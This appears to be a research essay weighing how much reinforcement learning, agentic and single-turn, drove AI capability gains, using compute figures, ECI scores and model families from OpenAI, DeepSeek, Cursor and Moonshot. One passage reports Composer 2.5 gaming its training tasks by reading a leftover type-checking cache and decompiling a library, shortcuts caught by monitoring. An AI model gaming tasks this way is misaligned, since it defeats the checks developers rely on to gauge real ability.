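| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The MATH figures illustrate this answer to the argument from switching thinking off. The 28 points came from reasoning about 30 times as long, or about 19 points for each tenfold increase and 6 for each doubling. At that rate, writing two to three times as many tokens would add 6 to 9 points, on top of the 6 from training. At least half of Claude 3.7's advantage with thinking off would then be due to its longer answers.

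Claude 3.7 scored 7.5 points above Claude 3.6 on the ECI. If the proportions from Ord's benchmarks applied there, only 0.6 to 2.8 of those points would remain at equal reasoning length. This estimate is rough because Ord's benchmarks cover mathematics and science, where long reasoning helps most.

The assumption that the two models share a base looks reasonable, since Anthropic measured nearly identical losses for them. Ord notes that if Claude 3.7 had a slightly better base, RL would account for even less of the gain. The assumption of a straight line is less reasonable, because scores can't go below 0% or above 100%. When Ord uses a curve instead, he still finds a smaller gain from RL at equal reasoning length than from longer reasoning.

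However, Claude 3.6 had already been through post-training, which may have included RL. The gain at equal length therefore covers only what was added between the two models, and may be less than RL's total contribution by then. The split also describes only one model upgrade at one company, early in the history of reasoning models.

Later models seem to perform considerably better at the same output length. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a reply to Ord, compares two OpenAI models on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. To solve about 27% of them, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell only threefold, so each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much. GPT-5.2 is therefore probably a larger model, and its size probably explains some of the improvement, but better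 training could still account for much of the ninefold reduction in tokens.

### Whether RL should get credit for longer reasoning

A model that hasn't learned to reason at length may gain very little from extra tokens. Much of the gain that Ord attributes to longer reasoning might therefore have been impossible without RL. A commenter on *How well does RL scale?* (2025), the forum version of a second essay by Ord, argues that RL raises the level at which further thinking stops helping. GPT-5 with a large amount of inference compute is far better than GPT-4 with the same amount. The commenter asks whether xAI could have matched the finished Grok 4 by running the pre-RL version a hundred times longer.

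Settling this for Claude would require one more measurement. The table gives MATH scores relative to Claude 3.6 at its normal length, where x is the missing result.

| | Normal length | 30 times longer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.6 | 0 | x |
| Claude 3.7 | +6 | +34 |

If Claude 3.6 gained nothing from 30 times as many tokens, x would be 0, and the whole 34 points would depend on the new training. If x were 20, the training would account for only 14 points at that length. Ord's split doesn't depend on x, because it first moves from Claude 3.6 up to the line for Claude 3.7 and then lengthens the reasoning. It measures how much of the gain a user gets only by using more tokens, but not how much the older model could have achieved with the same number of tokens.

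Epoch AI thinks x would be very low on some tasks. In its reply to Ord, it accepts that RL gains come largely with longer outputs, but says RL enabled models to do some tasks they previously couldn't do with any amount of run-time compute, including many of those METR uses. Ord doesn't dispute that RL taught models to use long chains of thought. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* he writes that enabling longer reasoning may be RL's most important legacy.

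So the two sides agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about what follows for costs. Ord is concerned that users pay for the extra tokens every time, whereas a developer pays for training once. Dan Hendrycks and Josh You are two of the critics Ord names. Hendrycks had argued that RL makes models much better within the same token budget, and the Claude data count against this for that generation of models. Josh You had argued that the growth in tokens was a one-off, after which the gains would come from RL itself. The FrontierMath comparison gives his claim some support, at least for the number of tokens needed to reach a fixed score.

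In judging whether progress depended on RL, it makes sense to credit RL with the gains from longer reasoning wherever the older model couldn't have used the extra tokens, which is probably true of most such gains on hard mathematics. But these gains require more tokens, so they shouldn't be treated as improvements in what a model can do with the same amount of computation.

Equal-length comparisons work less well for agents. A mathematics problem has short and long solutions, so researchers can measure how well a model does in 1,000 tokens. But a code repair that requires reading twelve files and running the tests after each edit can't be done in two actions. Epoch AI similarly notes that harder tasks often inherently need more steps. If an older agent loses track after ten actions and a newer one can keep going for forty, limiting both to ten would hide nearly everything the newer one learned.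 A split like Ord's would count that improvement as longer inference, even though agentic RL trains the ability to keep going.

### Separating agentic from single-turn RL

No published estimate from 2026 or earlier appears to divide the gains after pretraining between agentic and single-turn RL. Ivanov's regression combines the two in one coefficient. The estimates based on Claude 3.7 and o1 use tests without tools, from a time when agentic RL was only beginning.

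A regression could separate them in principle if it replaced the date with the things that changed:

ECI = a + b·L + s·S + g·A + n·N + e

S and A would be the amounts of single-turn and agentic RL each model received, and N would be the average number of tokens it generates per task. Developers would have to publish S and A for every model and, to account for distillation, disclose which models produced the trajectories used in fine-tuning.

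Even with those figures, 19 models would probably be too few. Developers expanded both kinds of RL over the same months, so S and A would rise together. If their correlation were 0.9, the margin of error on each coefficient would be about 2.3 times as wide as if they were unrelated. A margin of 2 points would become 4.6, which is larger than most plausible effects. Models in which the two did not rise together would help, such as one with a great deal of single-turn training and no agentic training.

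A single developer could learn more by training four versions of a model from the same base: one with neither kind of RL, two with one kind each, and one with both. If the developer gave the two single-method versions equal training compute and tested all four under the same token and action limits, the differences would show how much each method contributes and whether the two reinforce each other. The tests would need to include single-answer questions and long tasks, since a method could look unimportant on one and essential on the other.

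Outsiders could already run a weaker test by repeating Ivanov's regression twice on the same open models, once with scores on single-answer questions and once with scores on tasks that need tools. Unlike the comparison of ECI scores with time horizons, this would hold the quality of the base model fixed. Faster progress on the tasks with tools could still come from better coding data rather than agentic RL. Equal progress on both would be more informative, because it would be hard to explain if agentic RL had produced most of the gains.

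## How much computing reinforcement learning used and what it bought

Developers have published little about how much compute they used for RL. They have released a few ratios of RL to pretraining compute, and in December 2026 one company gave an upper bound on the total training compute for most of its models. Almost all of these figures combine single-turn and agentic RL.

### From o1 to Composer

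When OpenAI announced o3, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, the mathematics competition, against training compute. Epoch AI read from the chart that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, which had come out four months earlier. The chart almost certainly shows only RL compute, because an early version of o1 scored about 25% with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute, which would be very unlikely if that compute included pretraining.

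OpenAI did not say how much compute either model used. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that every company's spending on RL was still small, and that going from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. DeepSeek disclosed enough about R1 for Epoch AI to estimate that its RL used about 6 × 10²³ operations (individual additions and multiplications) and cost around $1 million. The table compares this with other models.

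| Model | RL compute, in operations | Compared with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ | Under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | About 10²³ | Under 1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ | About 20% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not published | About 100% |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | Not published | Over 100%, counting all post-training |

The first two models scored well with very little RL, and Llama-Nemotron Ultra was comparable to o1. But Nvidia had first fine-tuned its model on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, and Microsoft had used reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini. Their small RL budgets therefore don't include the RL already used to train R1 and o3-mini.

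The Grok 4 figure comes from xAI's launch video of July 2025, in which a chart suggests that RL used as much compute as pretraining. In *How well does RL scale?*, published that October, Ord guessed that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had nearly reached this point. The chart has a single colour for all RL, so it doesn't show how much of Grok 4's training involved tools.

Composer is more informative about agents because Cursor, the code editor company, trains it to work inside software projects. For Composer 1.5, released in early 2026, Cursor ran 20 times as much RL as before on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Cursor also said that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, according to Digital Applied, a marketing agency's blog.

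That ratio depends on how much computing the base model's pretraining used. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, so a company that started from a similar model could pass 100% with RL that used only about 3% as much computing as a 10²⁶-operation training run. Cursor's statement shows that agentic RL can account for most of the computing used to train a model, but not that Cursor used more RL than the largest developers.

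Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Digital Applied (2026) reports an estimate by the online-course company DataCamp that about 85% of the finished model's compute came from Cursor's own work. That would be almost six times as much as Moonshot used on the original. However, Cursor's share includes further next-token training on code, so agentic RL accounts for less than 85%.

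### Anthropic's ceiling

Radar Digital reports Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong thread, a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that this figure includes RL. These models therefore used less than about 170 times as much RL compute as DeepSeek-R1, even if RL took up nearly all of their training compute. If RL and pretraining used equal amounts, the limit would be about 80 times DeepSeek-R1's RL compute.

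The statement covers most Claude models but not necessarily the strongest. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks it is compatible with Mythos, Fable and probably Opus 5.5 having used more. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, quotes Greenblatt's guess that Mythos took about 10²⁷ operations and that larger or better pretraining was a substantial cause of its improvement. If Greenblatt is right, Anthropic's largest jump in 2026 is a poor example of progress from RL compute.

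Final training runs are also a small part of Anthropic's research spending. At the price Epoch AI used for DeepSeek-V3, about $6 million for 3 × 10²⁴ operations, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $200 million. Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). A $200 million run would be less than 5% of the research and development portion.

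The remainder could include experiments, failed runs, the generation of training data and work on larger models. Epoch AI warned in May 2025 that reasoning models might cost far more to develop than to train, because developers may have to try many sets of problems and scoring methods. A finished model's RL run could therefore use far less compute than the RL research behind it. Anthropic's totals don't show how much of its research budget went to RL.

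### Spending on environments

Agentic RL also needs environments, which take staff time and money to build. A count of computing operations leaves out both. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, says nearly half of its new data training projects involve RL environments. It sells simulated workplaces for tool use and computer use. For example, a model might have to reconcile conflicting records across two applications, and the scoring program would check the records rather than the model's account of what it did.

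This is some of the most direct evidence of demand for agentic training, because training a model to answer in one reply doesn't require a simulated workplace. But it comes from a company that sells environments, and it counts projects rather than money, so one large contract for written examples could be worth more than many small ones for environments.

Developers can also automate the work. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2. To make one kind of task, Cursor gives an agent a working codebase with many tests and has it remove a feature without breaking the rest of the software. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and Cursor scores the result with the original tests.

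Composer begins to solve most of its training problems during the run, and it learns nothing from problems it always solves, so Cursor has to keep adding harder ones. Extra compute is of little use without new tasks of the right difficulty, as Epoch AI had also warned.

Models can also find shortcuts in automated tasks. Composer 2.5 found a leftover type-checking cache, worked out its format and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another task, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library. Cursor caught these shortcuts with monitoring tools, but a developer that misses such shortcuts pays for compute that trains the model to look for them.

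### Why the early increases in RL were cheap

Ord used OpenAI's charts to estimate how much scores improve with more RL compute. The o1 announcement plotted AIME scores against RL compute and, separately, against inference compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. Raising inference compute a hundredfold took the score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. Raising RL compute by the same factor took it from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. The later o3 chart shows a rise from 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases, or 15.5 points each.

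Ten times as much RL compute therefore adds about half as many points as ten times as much inference compute. On a logarithmic scale, half of a tenfold increase is a factor of √10, or about 3.2, so *How well does RL scale?* equates ten times the RL compute with three times the inference compute.

OpenAI's comparison of the two models at different output lengths is consistent with this. o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which was trained with ten times as much RL. o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on SWE-bench and GPQA Diamond, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much RL GPT-5 received. The rate is therefore based mainly on one company's results in a mathematics competition, and could be quite different for agents.

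At this rate, RL was a bargain as long as it was a small part of training. If pretraining costs 1 and RL costs r, then increasing RL tenfold multiplies the total cost of training by

(1 + 10r) / (1 + r)

| RL before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after | Training cost multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 |
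| 1,000% | 11.00 | 101.00 | 9.2 |

Ord estimates that every row gives the same improvement, which users would otherwise need three times as many reasoning tokens to get. Training spending rises by 9% in the first row, but to five and a half times its previous level in the third. Ord concluded that one more tenfold increase after GPT-5 would be "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

But the third row can still be good value for a company with many users. Suppose pretraining and RL each cost $100 million, and answering users will cost $2 billion over the model's life. Increasing RL tenfold would cost another $900 million. Getting the same improvement by tripling the reasoning tokens would add $4 billion to the cost of answering users, assuming that cost rises in proportion. Longer reasoning becomes cheaper only at the next tenfold increase in RL, which would cost another $9 billion.

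These figures are invented but not far-fetched for Anthropic. Downing reports an estimate that the company spent up to a third of its $8.9 billion on serving customers. RL could therefore stay cheap somewhat beyond the point where it matches pretraining.

Ord also compared RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about a hundred times more pretraining compute, and two earlier studies suggest that such an increase has the same effect as using about a thousand times more inference compute. By his conversion between inference and RL, achieving another such step through RL would take a million times more RL compute. This estimate is much less certain than the threefold figure, because it combines two rough conversions and extends them far beyond the data.

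One reader replied that another thousandfold increase in RL should bring at least as much benefit as the last, because RL lets agents finish longer tasks and customers will pay more for the results. Ord answered that someone who pays about a dollar a day for a chatbot will not pay a thousand, though he thought some industrial users might accept much higher prices. Agentic RL would probably depend more on those users.

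### How much an attempt can teach

In a companion essay, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord offers a reason for RL's poor returns: it gives the model far less information per token than pretraining does. In pretraining, picking the next token out of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, and even once the model can predict most of the text, each token still supplies about 3 bits. In RL, an attempt graded only as pass or fail supplies at most 1 bit, however long it is.

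It supplies a full bit only if the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 90% of the time, the average falls to

−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits

Attempts in reasoning RL can exceed 10,000 tokens, so the model gets less than 0.0001 bits per token, about 30,000 times less than in pretraining. For agents, Ord guesses that o3 writes a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half, which gives less than a millionth of a bit per token. On these assumptions, agentic RL on long tasks supplies about a hundred times less information per token than reasoning RL on mathematics.

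Ord acknowledges that bits are not equally valuable. Whether a repair worked is always relevant to learning to repair software, while much of what a model learns from the internet is the exact wording of hasty comments. The figures are also upper limits, so a model may learn less than they suggest.

A reader also pointed out that if RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining for the same result, its curve would sit four tenfold steps to the right but rise just as steeply. A shallower slope requires the amount learned per operation to fall as training continues.

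Attempts that get longer during training could cause such a fall. While DeepSeek trained R1, the average length of its attempts grew roughly in line with the amount of training, from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If the length of attempts is proportional to the number of training steps so far, total compute grows with the square of the number of steps. A hundred times the compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope on a logarithmic chart. Ord accepted that his original explanation did not quite fit and thought this one might account for more of the effect. If it does, developers could reduce the effect by limiting the length of attempts.

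They can also learn more from each attempt than whether it passed or failed. If Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, then recovers and finishes the task, the final score hardly reflects the mistake. Cursor inserts a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's probabilities for its next tokens. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities without the hint, for that turn only. This corrects one decision in an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Cursor does not report how much compute the method saves, but the method shows that Ord's limit of 1 bit applies to a particular way of scoring, not to agentic RL in general.

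### Two forecasts and the record of 2026

In May 2025 Epoch AI predicted that the compute used in RL for reasoning would soon have to grow more slowly. If RL compute started near R1's 6 × 10²³ operations, it would have to grow about 170-fold to reach 10²⁶, roughly the scale of the largest training runs. At a tenfold increase every four months, that would take about nine months. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow.

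Under Ord's exchange rate, increasing RL compute tenfold every four months, or a thousandfold a year, has the same effect as using about 32 times the inference compute. If growth slows to fourfold a year, the effect is the same as only doubling inference compute. On the straight part of the AIME chart, those rates correspond to gains of about 46 and 9 points a year, so gains from RL compute alone would become five times slower.

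The forecast about budgets proved right for the companies that disclosed any data. xAI's chart came out two months later, and Cursor passed the same point in early 2026. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have not published comparable ratios. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic's and OpenAI's budgets were therefore growing at about the pace Epoch AI had expected for total training compute, although the number of operations can grow faster than spending because prices are falling.

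Most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute than the largest training runs of early 2025, so a shortage of total compute probably did not limit the size of their RL runs. Anthropic may have preferred to spend the compute on experiments, lacked enough suitable tasks, or wanted models that were cheap to serve.

Capability growth had not slowed by late 2026. OpenAI's standard models gained ECI points slightly faster in the year after GPT-5 than before it, and the pace of Anthropic's gains increased. Epoch AI had allowed for this possibility, noting that better data and algorithms might have caused most of the progress in reasoning models. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms, which fits the fact that some strong models used less than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI's pretraining also began to improve quickly in 2026.

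This leaves Ord's claim about the returns to compute mostly untested, because it concerns how much more compute improves models when the methods stay the same. He told readers that he expected progress to slow, but that his main claim was that growth in compute would contribute less to progress. His broader suggestion that companies may have lost the ability to turn compute into intelligence looks premature, particularly if a larger pretraining run produced much of the improvement in Mythos.

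### Budget shares and gain shares

If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points, most of a large RL compute budget goes to the last part of the improvement. OpenAI's o3 chart covers a ten-thousandfold increase in compute and a gain of about 62 points. If that gain were spread evenly across the tenfold increases, the first three would add about 46 points and use a tenth of the final compute. The last would add about 15.5 points, a quarter of the gain, and use the other 90%.

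So even if a company used 90% of its RL compute on agents, agentic training could have supplied much less than 90% of the gain from RL. It could also have supplied more, because agentic training may start from a low base on tasks that no other training covers. One reader of Ord's essay argued that RL might take 70% of the compute in a future training run, even if 5% would be best for skills that pretraining can also teach, because some valuable skills can't be learned from existing text. RL's large share might then reflect how much compute it takes to teach those skills.

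When Cursor trained Composer 2, lowering the pretraining loss improved the results of later RL, Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2*. Part of any improvement during RL therefore depends on the base model, however much compute each stage uses. Cursor put most of Composer 2.5's compute into its own training of an existing model, but it is now training a significantly larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times the total compute.

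## Scores of successive models built on the same or similar base

Like Cursor, other companies have trained an existing base model further instead of pretraining a new one. OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot have each released several successive models that are apparently built on the same base or on similar ones. These families are natural experiments because one stage of training changed much more than the others, although no researcher controlled the rest.

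Unless stated otherwise, the scores below come from a single edition of the ECI, which Epoch AI calculated on 1 September 2026 with 90% ranges. If the errors of two models are independent and their ranges extend by about m₁ and m₂ on either side, the margin on the difference between them is roughly

m = √(m₁² + m₂²)

GPT-4.5's score has a range of 134.9 to 139.4 (about ±2.25 points), and o1's has a range of 140.9 to 143.7 (±1.4). o1's 5.0-point lead therefore has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

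Epoch AI also takes each model's best result on each benchmark across its reasoning settings, so gains from longer reasoning count in full, with no adjustment for the cost of running the model.

### A larger pretraining run or reasoning RL

| OpenAI model | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | 124.1–130.7 |
| o1 (December 2024) | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | 137.6 | 134.9–139.4 |
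| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 137.5 | 134.7–139.0 |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | fixed by definition |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 149.6 | 148.6–150.8 |

With GPT-4.5, OpenAI tried to improve performance by pretraining a much larger model. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁶ operations, 18 times the figure for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 scored 8.6 points above GPT-4o. Two months earlier, o1, which OpenAI trained to reason at length, had scored 13.6 points above GPT-4o. GPT-5 later scored 12.4 points above GPT-4.5 with about a sixth of the training compute, although Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-5 speculative.

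Even the 8.6 points may overstate pretraining's contribution. GPT-4.1, a cheaper model that also answers without long reasoning, came out seven weeks after GPT-4.5 and scored practically the same. OpenAI could therefore get this much improvement on the ECI without a very large model, presumably through better data and post-training.

OpenAI never released a version of GPT-4.5 trained to reason, so the scores can't show what a large base and heavy RL would have achieved together. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that time was the main obstacle to combining them. Scaling up post-training takes a lot of good data and many experiments, which cost more on a larger model. OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, so it did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model. On this account, RL was the fastest way to improve models in 2025, but pretraining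 had not necessarily stopped working.

### Whether OpenAI's reasoning models share a base

In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. They conclude that 18 months of gains came from "post-training and scaling up RL compute alone". If they are right, the 21-point difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 comes almost entirely from what OpenAI added after pretraining.

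AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, written before GPT-5 came out, reconstructs the family differently, using API prices and knowledge cutoffs. A model's price is a clue to its size. Its knowledge cutoff is the date after which it has little information about the world, and post-training probably can't move that date by much. GPT-4o's cutoff is October 2023, while GPT-4.1 and o3 have cutoffs in mid-2024. The AI Futures Project therefore thinks OpenAI built the o3 it released in April 2025 on GPT-4.1.

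In December 2024 OpenAI announced impressive results for an earlier model also called o3, including on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. The organisers of ARC-AGI later confirmed that the released o3 was a different model. The AI Futures Project thinks the December version was based on GPT-4o and notes that it used about a hundred times as much compute per puzzle. Any comparison of o1 with "o3" therefore depends on which o3 produced the result.

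The two accounts may differ less than they seem to. A developer can give an old base a later cutoff by continuing to pretrain it on newer text. GPT-4.1 could be GPT-4o updated in this way, which would fit the nearly equal losses of GPT-4o and o3. The pattern of what the models remember from each month also tentatively suggests that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 come from one pretraining run, and that GPT-5.2 does not. However, GPT-4o handles speech directly and GPT-5 doesn't, which would be a little surprising if they shared a base.

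The choice of base model matters because GPT-4.1 already scored much higher than GPT-4o. If o3 started from GPT-4.1, reasoning training and longer thinking account for only 9.5 of the 18.0 points between GPT-4o and o3. The other 8.5 were already there in GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length. In that case, it would be too strong to credit the whole gain to "RL compute alone".

But some of those 8.5 points may have come indirectly from earlier RL runs. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI combines data from its training programmes and feeds it back into mid-training, and that developers keep logs of agents' attempts for later training.

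The dispute most weakens the comparison of o1 with o3, the pair in this family that bears most directly on agentic RL. o3 learned to use tools while reasoning, and it scored 4.4 points higher than o1. If o1 was built on GPT-4o and o3 on GPT-4.1, the better base model could explain much or all of that difference, so agentic RL may have contributed very little to o3's general score.

Progress within the family also slowed. From o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.1 in November, OpenAI's standard models gained 2.6 points, compared with about 8 for the industry trend over the same seven months. GPT-5.2 came out a month later and scored 3.7 points higher. Its pretraining loss was no better than that of the older models, so a better base isn't an obvious reason for the jump, and the earlier slowdown doesn't clearly show that RL on the old base was reaching its limit. OpenAI may also have used part of its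 progress during the slowdown to make its models cheaper.

### DeepSeek from V3 to V3.2

DeepSeek's models are easier to interpret because the company publishes the weights and describes how it trained them. The last two columns of the table give DeepSeek's self-reported scores on science questions (GPQA Diamond) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified).

| Model | ECI | GPQA Diamond | SWE-bench Verified |
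|---|---|---|---|
| V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | 59.1% | 42.0% with a fixed procedure |
| R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 71.5% | 49.2% with a fixed procedure |
| R1 (May 2025) | 142.0 | 81.0% | 57.6% with a fixed procedure, 44.6% as an agent |
| V3.2-Exp (September 2025) | 145.0 | 79.9% | 67.8% as an agent |
| V3.2 (December 2025) | 146.5 | 82.4% | 73.1% as an agent |

DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning RL to the same base as V3, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3 on the ECI, with a margin of error of about 4. Even this pair doesn't fully isolate the effect of reasoning RL, because DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 on reasoning from an early R1 model, which gave V3 some of the benefit. An updated V3 from March 2025, which still answered without long reasoning, scored 137.1, closing more than half of the gap to the first R1.

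The May version of R1 received more of the same kind of training and also reasoned at greater length, going from an average of about 12,000 tokens to 23,000 on AIME problems. Part of its 2.3-point gain therefore depended on more inference compute.

This version of R1 repaired 57.6% of the SWE-bench problems under the fixed procedure, in which a program asks the model to find the relevant code, then to write a repair, and so on, and the model only answers each request. It repaired 44.6% as an agent, deciding for itself what to do next. Reasoning RL had produced a model that was good at the individual steps but considerably worse at running the whole process.

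DeepSeek then changed its recipe. V3.2's training, as the company's technical report describes it, went roughly as follows:

- DeepSeek continued next-token training on about 1.8 trillion tokens in two stages, which extended the length of text the model could handle and introduced a cheaper way of reading it.
- It trained separate specialist models with RL, some for mathematics, programming and logic, and others for agentic coding, agentic search and general tool use.
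- It used the specialists' outputs to train a single model.
- It trained that model with RL on a mixture of reasoning tasks, agentic tasks and human preferences.

The agentic part contained about 85,000 tasks. According to Kourabi and Patel, 24,667 of these were coding tasks that DeepSeek extracted from GitHub. About 50,000 were search tasks, and about 4,400 came from over 1,800 environments that DeepSeek generated automatically. For example, a model might have to plan a trip that satisfies many constraints on price and timing. A program can easily check such a plan, but finding a good one takes many queries.

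From the May version of R1 to V3.2-Exp, the score on GPQA, a test of science questions, fell by about a point, while the agentic SWE-bench score rose by 23 points. One would expect this if the new agentic training had produced most of the change. It doesn't prove that, because DeepSeek also added nearly a trillion tokens of text at each of the two stages, and the final model could have learned to act as an agent by imitating the specialists' outputs. But more general pretraining should have raised the GPQA score as well.

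V3.2-Exp and V3.2 have the same architecture, so this pair comes closer to isolating the effect of post-training. The SWE-bench score rose by 5.3 points and the GPQA score by 2.5. The ECI rose by 1.5, within the margin of 2.6. DeepSeek expanded its agentic tasks between the two versions but also did more RL overall, so the comparison doesn't fully separate agentic RL from other RL.

Over the whole chain of models, DeepSeek gained 13.4 ECI points while total training compute grew by about 27%, from 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations in Epoch AI's estimates. About a third of the gain, 4.5 points, came after May 2025, when agentic training became prominent. A third is a generous estimate of agentic RL's contribution to the general score, since the same months included more reasoning RL and more pretraining. Agentic RL's contribution to software repair was probably much larger.

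### DeepSeek's updates in 2026

DeepSeek pretrained a new base for V4-Pro on more than 32 trillion tokens, over twice as many as for V3, and released a preview in April 2026. The preview scored 149.2, only 2.8 points above V3.2, although Epoch AI estimates that it took 2.3 times as much compute. The finished version, released in August, scored 155.2. The update added 5.9 points (with a margin of 2.6) in under four months, about twice as much as the new base had added at first.

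DeepSeek (2026) advertised the August release as a major upgrade for agents. SemiAnalysis notes that it has the same structure as the preview, plus a module for speculative decoding, which speeds up output by drafting several tokens ahead. That module shouldn't make the model more capable, so the improvement must come from further training.

The smaller V4-Flash changed in the same way. TechNode's *DeepSeek puts V4-Flash API into public beta* (2026) reports that DeepSeek retrained the model for the July version without changing the preview's structure or size. Its score on Terminal Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, rose from 61.8 to 82.7, according to FriendliAI's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The preview of the much larger V4-Pro had scored 72.1. Three months of further training thus raised V4-Flash's score by more than the gap between the smaller and larger previews.

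These pairs are strong examples of progress without a larger model, and the company's emphasis on agents suggests that it trained for agentic tasks. However, "retrained" could include additional next-token training, and DeepSeek could also have fine-tuned V4-Flash on the outputs of a stronger model. Neither pair therefore shows that agentic RL, rather than imitation of good agents, caused the gain.

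The next model shows a similar imbalance between agentic and single-answer tests. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that the score on Deep-SWE, a test of long software tasks, rose from 54.4% to 74.2%, while GPQA Diamond rose only from 89.9% to 90.9%. GPQA had less room to improve, so it is fairer to compare the odds of success, p / (1 − p):

- Deep-SWE: from 1.19 to 2.88, an increase by a factor of 2.4
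- GPQA Diamond: from 8.9 to 10.0, an increase by a factor of 1.1

So the ceiling doesn't explain the difference. But V4.1-Flash also improved at competitive programming, with a Codeforces rating of 3471, up from 3289. Under the usual formula for such ratings, it would beat the older model about 74% of the time. These problems don't require exploring a software project, so V4.1-Flash probably became better at reasoning about code in general. Its designers also changed how the model stores earlier tokens, which may have required new pretraining.

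### Models trained to act and models trained to think

Moonshot reversed DeepSeek's order, training Kimi K2 to use tools before training it to reason at length. For K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real tools and generated over 20,000 artificial ones. Simulated users and agents worked through tasks with these tools, and Moonshot used the successful trajectories for supervised fine-tuning. It then trained the model with RL on tasks with checkable answers and on tasks graded against written criteria.

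K2 and the May version of R1 make a useful contrast because they came out within seven weeks of each other and their general scores are close.

| | Kimi K2 | R1 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis of post-training | Using tools | Long reasoning |
| ECI | 140.6 | 142.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.1% | 81.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified, as an agent | 65.8% | 44.6% |

K2 was 21 points better than R1 at repairing software, although R1 was better at science questions. The two models have different bases, and each company used its own software to run the agent, so a difference of a few points would mean little. But a gap this large in favor of the model that is worse at reasoning is good evidence that training to act matters for agentic work. K2 learned much of how to act from example trajectories, though, and only part of it from RL.

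Four months later Moonshot released K2 Thinking, which reasons at length between tool calls and can make two or three hundred calls in a row. It scored 5.5 points above K2 on the ECI, with a margin of error of about 3 points. In Moonshot's own comparison with K2's September version, the score on AIME 2025 rose from 51.0% to 94.5%, but the score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 69.2% to 71.3%. On BrowseComp, which requires persistent web searching, it rose from 7.4% to 60.2%.

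So an agent could repair most of the software in this benchmark without long reasoning, while difficult searches seem to need reasoning and tool use together. We can't tell how much agentic RL contributed to K2 Thinking's search results, because Moonshot added long reasoning and more practice with tools at the same time. The additional training was substantial, since Epoch AI estimates that total compute rose by 40% between the two models, from 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. Kourabi and Patel believe that RL environments bought from outside suppliers played a huge part in K2 Thinking's improvement.

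Alibaba released a similar pair in July 2025, Qwen3-Coder and Qwen3-235B-Thinking. It pretrained Qwen3-Coder on 7.5 trillion tokens, about 70% of them code, and then trained it with RL on long software tasks, running up to 20,000 environments in parallel. Of the two, only Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which Alibaba trained mainly to reason, produces a long chain of thought.

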